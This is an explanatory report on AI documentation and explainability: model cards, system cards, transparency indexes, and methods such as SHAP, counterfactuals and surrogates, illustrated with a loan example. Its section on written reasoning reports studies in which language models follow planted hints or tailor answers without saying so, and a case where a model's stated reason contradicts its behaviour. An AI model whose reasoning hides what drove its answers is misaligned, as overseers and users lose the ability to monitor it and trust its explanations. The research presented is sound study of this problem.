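The average gap was about 35 points for end users, just under 20 for builders and a little over 20 for policymakers. Only 28 per cent of end users said that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53 per cent of builders and 49 per cent of policymakers. The largest gap for end users, 55 points, was for indications of how confident the system is in its answer.

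The three groups rated importance almost equally but differed in what they believed was available. End users may have less access, or they may not know where to look. Only 29 per cent of end users, compared with 73 per cent of builders, had heard of or used system cards, the long reports that developers publish on released models. The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured perceptions and did not check the tools. The gap scores also exclude everyone who answered "I don't know", which was 121 of the 400 respondents in the case of independent audits.

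Respondents rated every feature as important, with averages of about 4 or more out of 5, so the ratings do little to help a developer set priorities. Asking respondents to choose three features for a specific task was more informative. For example, 12 per cent of end users chose a statement of what the system should and shouldn't be used for when the task was to find out where the magnetic north pole is, compared with 44 per cent when they were asking about a headache that had lasted four hours.

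## Which documents do developers produce, and do they contain what readers need?

Many end users wanted a statement of proper and improper uses for the headache question. This is a standard field in a model card, one of three main documents that developers publish. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a model, and a system card describes a released product, including the safeguards around the model. Documents with a wider scope tend to be longer and less standardised.

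### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the narrowest of these documents in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018 and was finalized in 2021. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where even cheap components come with a sheet listing their operating conditions and test results. Machine learning had no equivalent, so engineers often trained models on data whose history they didn't know.

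The final version has more than fifty questions in seven groups. Gebru and colleagues wrote them for people creating a dataset, who should think about the questions before they start collecting data, and for people deciding whether to use one. The table applies each group of questions to the loan software from the earlier sections.

| Group | What it tells the reader | Example question for the loan data |
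|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why the dataset exists and who paid for it | Did the bank collect these records to train a model or to run accounts? |
| Composition | What is in it and what is missing | How many of the borrowers are self-employed? |
| Collection | Where the data came from and whether people agreed | Do the records include applicants whom the bank refused? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the creators changed | Does "default" mean one missed payment or three? |
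| Uses | What the data is fit and unfit for | Can it support decisions on mortgages as well as car loans? |
| Distribution | Who may have it, and on what terms | May the developer show a sample to an auditor? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects it, and for how long | What happens when a borrower proves that a record is wrong? |

The question about refused applicants matters because a bank knows whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model trained only on accepted borrowers may therefore be unreliable for applicants who don't resemble them, and a developer who bought the data without a datasheet might never find out.

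In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a companion document called a model card, with nine sections on one or two pages. They hoped its readers would include other developers, companies buying a model, policymakers and people affected by the model's decisions.

| Sections | Question they answer |
|---|---|
| Model details | Which version is this, who built it, and under what licence? |
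| Intended use | What should people use it for, and what shouldn't they? |
| Factors; metrics | For which groups or conditions might performance vary, and how did the developer measure it? |
| Evaluation data; training data | What did the developer test the model on, and what did it learn from? |
| Quantitative analyses | How well does it work for each group, and for combinations of groups? |
| Ethical considerations; caveats and recommendations | Which risks remain, and what should the user check next? |

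The quantitative analyses were the main innovation in model cards, because an average can hide a serious fault. Suppose one applicant in ten is self-employed, and the loan software misjudges 26 per cent of them but only 6 per cent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 8 per cent. A bank that sees only this figure will not notice the problem, but a proper model card will reveal it by listing the error rate for each group. IBM's FactSheets contain similar information, but their fields can vary with the reader.

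### What a current system card covers

The short card looked inadequate for large language models, because they have thousands of uses and much of their safety depends on filters and rules outside the model. Meta used the term "system card" in 2022 for explanations of how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI helped make the term the usual name for a long safety report when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards have no common template, so the table shows how one example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), divides its pages.

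| Part | First page | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety overview | 4 | What did OpenAI conclude? |
| Model data and training | 6 | What went into the model? |
| Internal deployment | 7 | How does OpenAI use the model itself? |
| Model safety | 7 | Does it handle harmful or sensitive requests properly? |
| Robustness | 13 | Can users, or instructions hidden in a web page, get round its safeguards? |
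| Health; hallucinations | 17 | Is it reliable on medical questions, and does it make things up? |
| Alignment | 20 | Does it obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users? |
| Monitorability | 43 | Could an overseer detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning? |
| Preparedness | 71 | Does it have dangerous capabilities? |

The card does well on requirements to report risks and tests. It has separate sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research, so it addresses the duty under California's SB 53 to state how far outsiders took part. SB 53 lets developers put the required transparency report inside a system card. An assessor using the LIST and RISE mapping could also tick "check for model cards" simply because the document exists.

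The same assessor would have trouble with the next activity, which calls for datasheets on where the data came from and what it contains. Alignment and monitorability together take up about fifty pages, while data and training take up about one, which is too little to answer most of the fifty-odd questions in a datasheet. A firm that builds loan software on GPT-6 Astra would still have to get much of that information from OpenAI by contract.

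Anthropic makes much the same choice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed, although the models came with a lengthy system card. But Anthropic does keep a dated list of corrections. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for these models in June, it noted that it had put the wrong model's name on several figures and misstated the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test. An evaluator who had quoted the first version could tell from this whether the changes affected her conclusions.

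Length is also a problem. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most of these cards, skips much of their content. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) explained that many items have to be there "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as a reader would expect. A non-specialist reader, such as a bank's procurement officer, will probably skip more.

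### STREAM, a standard for reporting test results

Even a reader who finds the right page needs to know how the developer got the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting this, with 28 criteria in six groups. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The team started from one member's earlier checklist and revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

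| Group | Criteria | What the reader should be able to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would matter, and what a question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who or what marked the answers, and how far the markers agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance |
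| Model performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and how they change under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts, or some other point of comparison, did on the same test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long it had to decide before release |

McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a developer could satisfy with a vague sentence. They rejected "Does it describe how the test was developed?" and instead asked, for instance, whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and a further requirement for the full point. Each also comes with a model answer, called a "gold standard" example.

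One criterion requires the developer to state, at minimum, whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the developer must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly, and state whether it set them before or after running the test.

The gold standard example for this criterion describes an invented multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems. The developer registered in advance, with an outside body, that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. Human novices with an undergraduate science background scored 60 per cent, and picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores lower very probably lacks the skill. A score of 60 per cent or more would be only minor evidence of the skill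 and would lead to further tests. The developer also admits that about 30 per cent of the questions cover techniques that most weapon-makers would not use.

If a model scored 55 per cent on such a test, a report that gave the score and called it "not concerning" would probably earn nothing on this criterion. The report would earn half a point if it added that a low score on this test is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill. It would earn the full point if it gave the 60 per cent threshold, explained the reason for it and said that the developer had set it beforehand. Only in the last case could an outsider disagree with something specific, for example by arguing that the novices were badly chosen.

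The standard measures only whether readers have what they need to notice a test's faults, so a developer that runs a poor test and describes it fully will score well. A high score doesn't mean that the model is safe or that the tests were good. Developers may leave out sensitive details, such as the name of a pathogen or a way around the safeguards, without losing points. They must confirm in the report that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, which then vouches for them.

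Everything else has to be in the model report. A developer gets no credit for information in a benchmark's original paper, or in a separate document such as one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, unless the model report repeats it. This saves readers a search but will make already very long documents a little longer.

### What researchers found in published documents

The largest study of model cards is *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), by Weixin Liang and colleagues. They collected the cards in 2022 from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and checked which of the platform's recommended sections developers had filled in. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Roughly three in four cards had something on training, but only about one in six covered limitations,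 a similar share covered evaluation, and about one in fifty mentioned environmental impact.

These figures probably overstate how informative the cards are, since a section can count as filled when it contains one uninformative sentence. The figures are also four years old, and most of the cards came from small teams or individuals with no legal duty to write one. Still, developers wrote about how they trained a model far more often than about where it fails, which is what a deployer most needs to know.

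*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) derived 43 requirements for a model's documentation from 26 ethics guidelines, including the EU checklist ALTAI. It then looked for these requirements in three documentation templates and ten real model cards. Five of the cards came from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and the other five came from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

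The original model card template covers 20 of the 43 requirements, and the FactSheet template covers 24. Together, the five praised cards covered 13, and the five trending cards covered 11. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results in some way. None covered explainability, and none discussed trade-offs between goals such as accuracy and fairness, which the guidelines often mention. Only one card reported on an audit.

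Ten cards is a small sample, and one researcher did most of the coding in each round. Some requirements, such as a procedure for handling liability claims, would be odd for a free model from a small team. But choosing cards that others had praised should have favoured the developers, so the selection is unlikely to explain the poor coverage.

Frontier companies publish far more than this. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed how informative that material is using STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write. They scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. Usually two of them scored each test independently, though at first only one scored the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements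 and sent the results to the companies for comment.

Some STREAM criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 of the 28 can apply to one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. If each criterion is judged by the best of the three companies' reports, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met and 8 were fully met, so a developer could improve a good deal by copying its competitors' best practices.

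No company met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question in its report or stated there what evidence would have changed its conclusion about risk. Anthropic had used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of simple facts or the ability to plan.

A missing detail can also lead readers to the wrong conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as its earlier model o1, which suggests no progress. In the version OpenAI used, the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have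 followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference, as it did when it changed the format of another test.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the companies have since replaced all three models. OpenAI's newest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), gives some support for that impression. It puts the tests used to judge whether the model has reached a danger threshold under separate headings from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results mattered most to the decision. This is close to what one of the STREAM criteria requires. Finding out whether the tests themselves are better described would require a new round of scoring.

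### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Whereas STREAM covers one kind of test for one kind of risk, the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers everything a company discloses about its main general-purpose model, from the data to the customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. One indicator, for example, calls for the name of the company's web crawler and how websites can opt out of it.

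The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, well ahead of the average of 36 for a middle group of seven that included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how those models affect the economy. They published many evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers.

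The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall since then comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators. That edition also scored some companies for the first time, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies scored in both years lost a combined 93 points, most of them from Mistral (37) and Meta (29).

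The index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is true or useful. It is also a year old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that the index covers models such as o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Since then, the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 have taken effect, and they may have changed what companies publish.

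### Why the gaps remain

One possible cause is that developers answer only the questions they are given. More than half of the requirements listed by Puhlfürß and colleagues are missing from the model card template, and its section on ethical considerations is vague and near the end. There is some evidence that a better prompt changes what people notice. In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 participants a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a problem. The 11 who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

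In 2023 the index's team scored companies on whatever they had already published, but in 2024 it asked them to submit reports against the same 100 indicators. The companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Others clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data, which is also useful to know. The companies knew that the team would publish their scores, so the effect of being asked can't be separated from the effect of being ranked.

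Missing questions can't fully explain the gaps, because developers also leave existing questions blank. About five in six cards had nothing in the limitations section that Hugging Face recommended. The 2024 gains did not last, and only seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index wrote their own reports. Those seven scored considerably higher than the others, but they may also have cared more about transparency to begin with.

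Developers could often fill the gaps in their reports with little work. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many STREAM criteria in a few sentences, and a developer can often copy the number of questions or the human experts' scores from the paper that introduced a benchmark. Time pressure better explains the gaps, since safety teams often finish their reports just before a commercial release. Some information does take a lot of work to collect, such as the origin of billions of web pages, especially if nobody recorded it at the time.

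Confidentiality justifies withholding some items. A full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards could help an attacker, and rivals could copy a recipe for training data. But confidentiality rarely justifies saying nothing, because a developer can redact a dangerous question while still disclosing what kind of question it is, or show the details to an independent body. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, which shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main asset is a leading model.

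Legal liability seems to lead developers to disclose less about their data and more about their tests. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a developer that publishes a list of its data sources may give future claimants evidence. Fear of liability could also encourage companies to include long, routine test results, so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding a risk. This would fit the GPT-6 Astra card, which has about one page on data and dozens on tests, but no study has established that liability is the cause.

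The customers may matter more than any of these. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what went into their models. Business customers have their own legal duties and can switch suppliers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just four business-focused companies and one of them, Amazon, was also in the middle group.

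### Does disclosure lead to accountability?

Better templates and fuller cards would not satisfy everyone. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people wrongly assume that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. They described ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to these documents. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can use it to make the powerful change their behaviour. An organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. A reader who sees one component may still not understand how the whole system of people and machines behaves, and that system may have changed by the time anyone reads about it. Transparency can also leave individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it alone.

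The objection applies to a refused loan applicant, who could read an entire system card and learn nothing about her own refusal. Even if the card showed that the software often misjudges self-employed people, she couldn't make the bank retrain it or switch suppliers. The bank could still cite the published card as proof of its openness.

The usual reply is that she doesn't have to act on these documents herself, because readers with more power can act on them for her benefit. A bank can refuse to buy software without a datasheet, a regulator can compare a company's published framework with its conduct and seek a penalty, and a specialist can publish a correction, as happened with the virology test. Because OpenAI had stated which answer format it used, outsiders could see that the 59 per cent was not comparable with SecureBio's later results. The higher scores of companies that sell to businesses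 also suggest that developers disclose more when their readers can choose another supplier.

This reply answers the objection about power only where such a reader exists and has an interest in the applicant's problem. A bank may care more about its overall losses than about errors affecting one applicant in ten, so it could read the error rate for self-employed people and still buy the software. Ananny and Crawford would also say, fairly, that even a motivated regulator can't tell from a model card what happens when a loan officer overrides a score. A developer can reduce the first problem by deciding, before publishing each figure, who must act on it. For the loan software, the contract could require the bank to review by hand every refusal of a self-employed applicant while the card shows an error rate above 10 per cent for that group.

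## Which explanation methods can meet an explainability requirement?

A bank can learn from a model card that its loan software often misjudges self-employed people, but a refused applicant needs the reasons for her own result. Researchers have built many methods for explaining individual results. Different methods help answer different questions, so if a requirement specifies only "an explanation", the developer can choose whichever is easiest to supply. Once interviews or question-driven design have shown what readers want to know, the developer can choose a kind of method that fits the question.

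| Reader's question | Kind of method | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors counted? | Attribution | A share of the result for each input |
| What would have changed the result? | Counterfactual explanation | A changed input that leads to a different result |
| What are the general rules? | An interpretable model, or a surrogate (a simple model that imitates a complex one) | Rules or points that apply to everyone |
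| How did it get there? | A language model's written reasoning | Text that the model produces on the way to its answer |

### Attribution: dividing up a credit score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which has become one of the most widely used attribution methods. It relies on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the share of input *i* is

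φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*. *f(S)* is the model's expected output when someone knows only the inputs in *S*, so the last bracket measures how much learning *i* changes this expected output. The first bracket weights that change by the chance that exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i* when someone reveals the inputs one at a time in random order.

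Suppose the loan software uses only income and debt to give a risk score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The expected score is 0.30 with neither factor known. For one applicant, it is 0.50 with only her income known, 0.40 with only her debt known, and 0.70 with both. The two factors can be added in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
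| Income first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Debt first | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average (the share) | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The shares sum to 0.40, the difference between her score and the starting point of 0.30. Low income alone adds 0.20 and high debt alone adds 0.10, so the remaining 0.10 comes from their combination. The Shapley rule splits this 0.10 equally, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the applicant.

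Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only rule with three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes to rely on it more. But exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because even 20 inputs form more than a million groups. Software therefore approximates the shares, often by assuming that the inputs are independent. Income and debt usually aren't, so the calculation may depend on combinations of the two that few real applicants have.

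LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of an application, has the model score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The sum's weights show which inputs matter for applicants like this one. Because LIME picks the copies at random, two runs can give the same applicant different reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty and others.

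### Counterfactuals: finding a change that would have worked

The same applicant earns $30,000 and owes $15,000, and the bank refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.60. The developer reruns the software with other values and finds that her score would be 0.59 if she owed $11,000. The counterfactual explanation is "If you had owed $11,000 instead of $15,000, the bank would have accepted you." If her debt stayed the same, she would have to earn $42,000 to be accepted.

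Income has a larger share of her score than debt, but paying off $4,000 of debt may be her easiest way to get the loan. The two explanations don't conflict, because the shares compare her with the average applicant, while the counterfactual compares her with a slightly different version of herself whom the bank would accept. Nobody could work out the $4,000 from the shares, because subtracting debt's 0.15 from her score gives 0.55, which is below the limit but doesn't correspond to any particular amount of debt.

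Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this method for people affected by automated decisions, partly because a company can use it without revealing how its model works. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a different result in future. Counterfactuals suit the last aim best. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal learns only about her debt, so she won't discover that the bank recorded her income wrongly. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which would help her if one concerned income. They leave open how to measure the "smallest" change, so the developer must decide how a $4,000 cut in debt compares with a $12,000 rise in pay.

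### Surrogates and models that people can read

An auditor who wants the general rules can ask for a surrogate or for a model simple enough to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for the readable model when the stakes are high. A useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

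A surrogate can also match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race, even though the model never uses race. She would prefer to call surrogates "summaries of predictions".

Her alternative is a list of three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors. A defendant can check the list by hand, and being able to read the rules lets him object that they treat every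 18-year-old man as a likely offender.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this explanation can omit what changed the answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that a professor supposedly favoured or one hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is a poor sign that an explanation is faithful.

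Both models are now old. Young ran the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. These figures depend partly on how the text is classified, since three methods gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases. Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half of them, the answer alone did not reveal the hint. In 11.8 per cent, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

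Whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer can also depend on where the information came from. A bank's AI agent might learn what a loan officer wants to hear by reading her message or by retrieving old emails with a search tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models identical text about a user's preferences, both in the user's message and through a tool. When the answers followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention the decision to tailor the answer if the text had come through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it.

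Other results are more encouraging. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared simple hints with hints that a model has to decode. All eleven models, including GPT-5.5, followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. Most followed the encoded hints only slightly more often than expected by chance. It may therefore be harder for a model to hide an influence that it has to work out, although the experiment can't show whether the models failed to decode the hints or ignored them.

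*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint in the prompt. This is a fair point about the word "faithful", because a text can be incomplete without being false. But it doesn't help a developer who has promised to give the main reasons, since an omitted reason may have decided the case. Reviewers can use written reasoning to spot problems, but if it doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor had no effect.

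### Turning "explainable" into acceptance criteria

A developer can replace the word "explainable" with four criteria. The pass marks below are illustrative and apply to the loan-refusal notice.

| Criterion | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the explanation matches what the model computes | Change the inputs in 200 applications, rescore them, and compare the results with the notices | All 200 notices name the right three inputs |
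| Stability: the same case gets the same explanation | Produce each notice twice, then again after changing income by $10 | The same three inputs in at least 195 of 200 |
| Measured understanding: readers can use the explanation | Ask 200 customers to predict the result of changed applications, giving the notice to half of them | Those with the notice are right at least 20 percentage points more often |
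| Time to answer: the explanation arrives while it is still useful | Time 1,000 requests on an ordinary working day | 95 per cent within two seconds |

The test for fidelity depends on the explanation method. For a counterfactual, the tester enters the changed application and sees whether the software accepts it. For a surrogate, she measures its agreement with the software on new applications, including some close to the limit, where errors change decisions.

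For a language model, she can test whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five predictor models guess how another model would answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of its first answer. They divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

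If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, including stronger models. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when the sexes were swapped.

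Some explanations barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. In one check, the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and in another they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. Gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Judging the maps by eye was unreliable, because some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of the network.

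*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified version, so a developer should run them on its own kind of data. Perfect fidelity isn't enough, because a tautology can be perfectly faithful, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out. For example, "The bank refused you because your score was over the limit" is true but gives the applicant no useful information.

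**Stability.** If the reasons change between two runs on the same application, the method's random sampling is probably the cause, and more samples should help. If they change only when income changes by $10, the model itself may be erratic, and a better explanation method won't fix that. An explanation can also be stable and wrong, as the edge detector shows, so a stability test can't replace a fidelity test.

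**Measured understanding.** In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people to predict a "robot's" yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations improved their accuracy. When language models did the same task, the size of the improvement depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. A company should therefore finalize its questions before it sees any results.

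People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily use the model well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main design, the model used either two or eight factors, and participants saw its predictions with or without its formula. The predictions were the same for everyone. People who saw the two-factor formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-factor model without its formula.

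The model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Too much information probably caused this, because the difference almost disappeared when a message pointed out the odd layout. Participants who could see a formula also caught more errors in an experiment where everyone gave their own estimate before seeing the model's. The participants were members of the public, so loan officers may behave differently, but the bank could easily copy the design by including a few applications that the software gets badly wrong and counting how many the officers catch.

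**Time to answer.** A loan officer with a customer at her desk needs reasons within seconds, while an applicant needs them before her deadline to contest the decision. Speed can conflict with the other criteria because using more samples makes attributions more stable but slower to compute. The developer should therefore test all four criteria with the same settings. Otherwise, it could report the fidelity of a slower version than the one it sells.

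### Requirements for systems that explain themselves

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) argues that the definition of an explanation should include correctness and measured understanding. It draws nine requirements for self-explaining systems from earlier research. The system must be able to produce explanations, adapt their wording and content to the reader, and use models of the user, the situation and itself. It must also be able to explain either a single event or its general behaviour, and to do so before, during or after the event. The timing requirement does not cover how quickly the system must explain.

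Under their revised definition, an explanation is "provably correct" information that measurably helps a particular kind of reader to understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. This would stop a developer from claiming success just because the system displays some text. To count as correct, an explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Engineers may have such a model of a system that they designed from explicit rules, but nobody has a usable one for a large neural network. Read literally, the definition would therefore mean that most of the methods above produce no explanations.

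Leue and colleagues applied their list to two hypothetical traffic scenarios, one involving an ambulance driver at a busy junction. They set no thresholds. For learned models, a developer would do better to require correctness within a stated error rate and to publish the test.

### Explanation Cards

The cards proposed by Günther and colleagues state the limits of an explanation in plain language. Their sample loan card, based on a simple model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as she saves more than that amount and doesn't open a checking account. The card also says that her housing doesn't matter, but that a new job or another dependant may change the result. Without the card, an applicant would be unlikely to guess that opening a checking account could lead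 to a refusal.

A second card is for doctors who use SHAP with a model that predicts heart disease. Suppose SHAP shows that age lowers a 43-year-old's risk score by 0.22 but contributes nothing to a 53-year-old's. A doctor who concludes that the model would rate the same patient as a higher risk at 53 may be wrong, because changing the age can also change the contributions of the other factors. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, the plotted contribution of age rises as the patient gets older, although the predicted risk falls.

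To check for this, the card takes the 50 most similar patients, changes each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and shows the range of changes in predicted risk. If the range is narrow and follows the SHAP plot, the doctor can read the plot as showing how predicted risk changes with age. If the range is wide, the card displays a warning against reading it that way.

The cards can show that an explanation is nearly useless, for example because its advice holds only if circumstances barely change, but they can't fix the explanation. Each combination of method and use needs its own card, and the provider has to run extra analyses on the model. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards reduce misreadings, so a bank that adopts them should still measure how well its customers understand the explanations.

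### Is a misleading explanation worse than none?

An applicant who receives a convincing false reason may spend months paying off debt when her income was the problem, whereas one who receives no reason knows that she has to ask. If 10 notices in 100 name the wrong factor, ten people act on bad advice and the other 90 can't tell that theirs is sound. Rudin argues on these grounds that people can't trust explanations with a known error rate, or the model behind them. False reasons could also make bad decisions harder to challenge, because a refusal with a plausible explanation looks as if someone has checked it.

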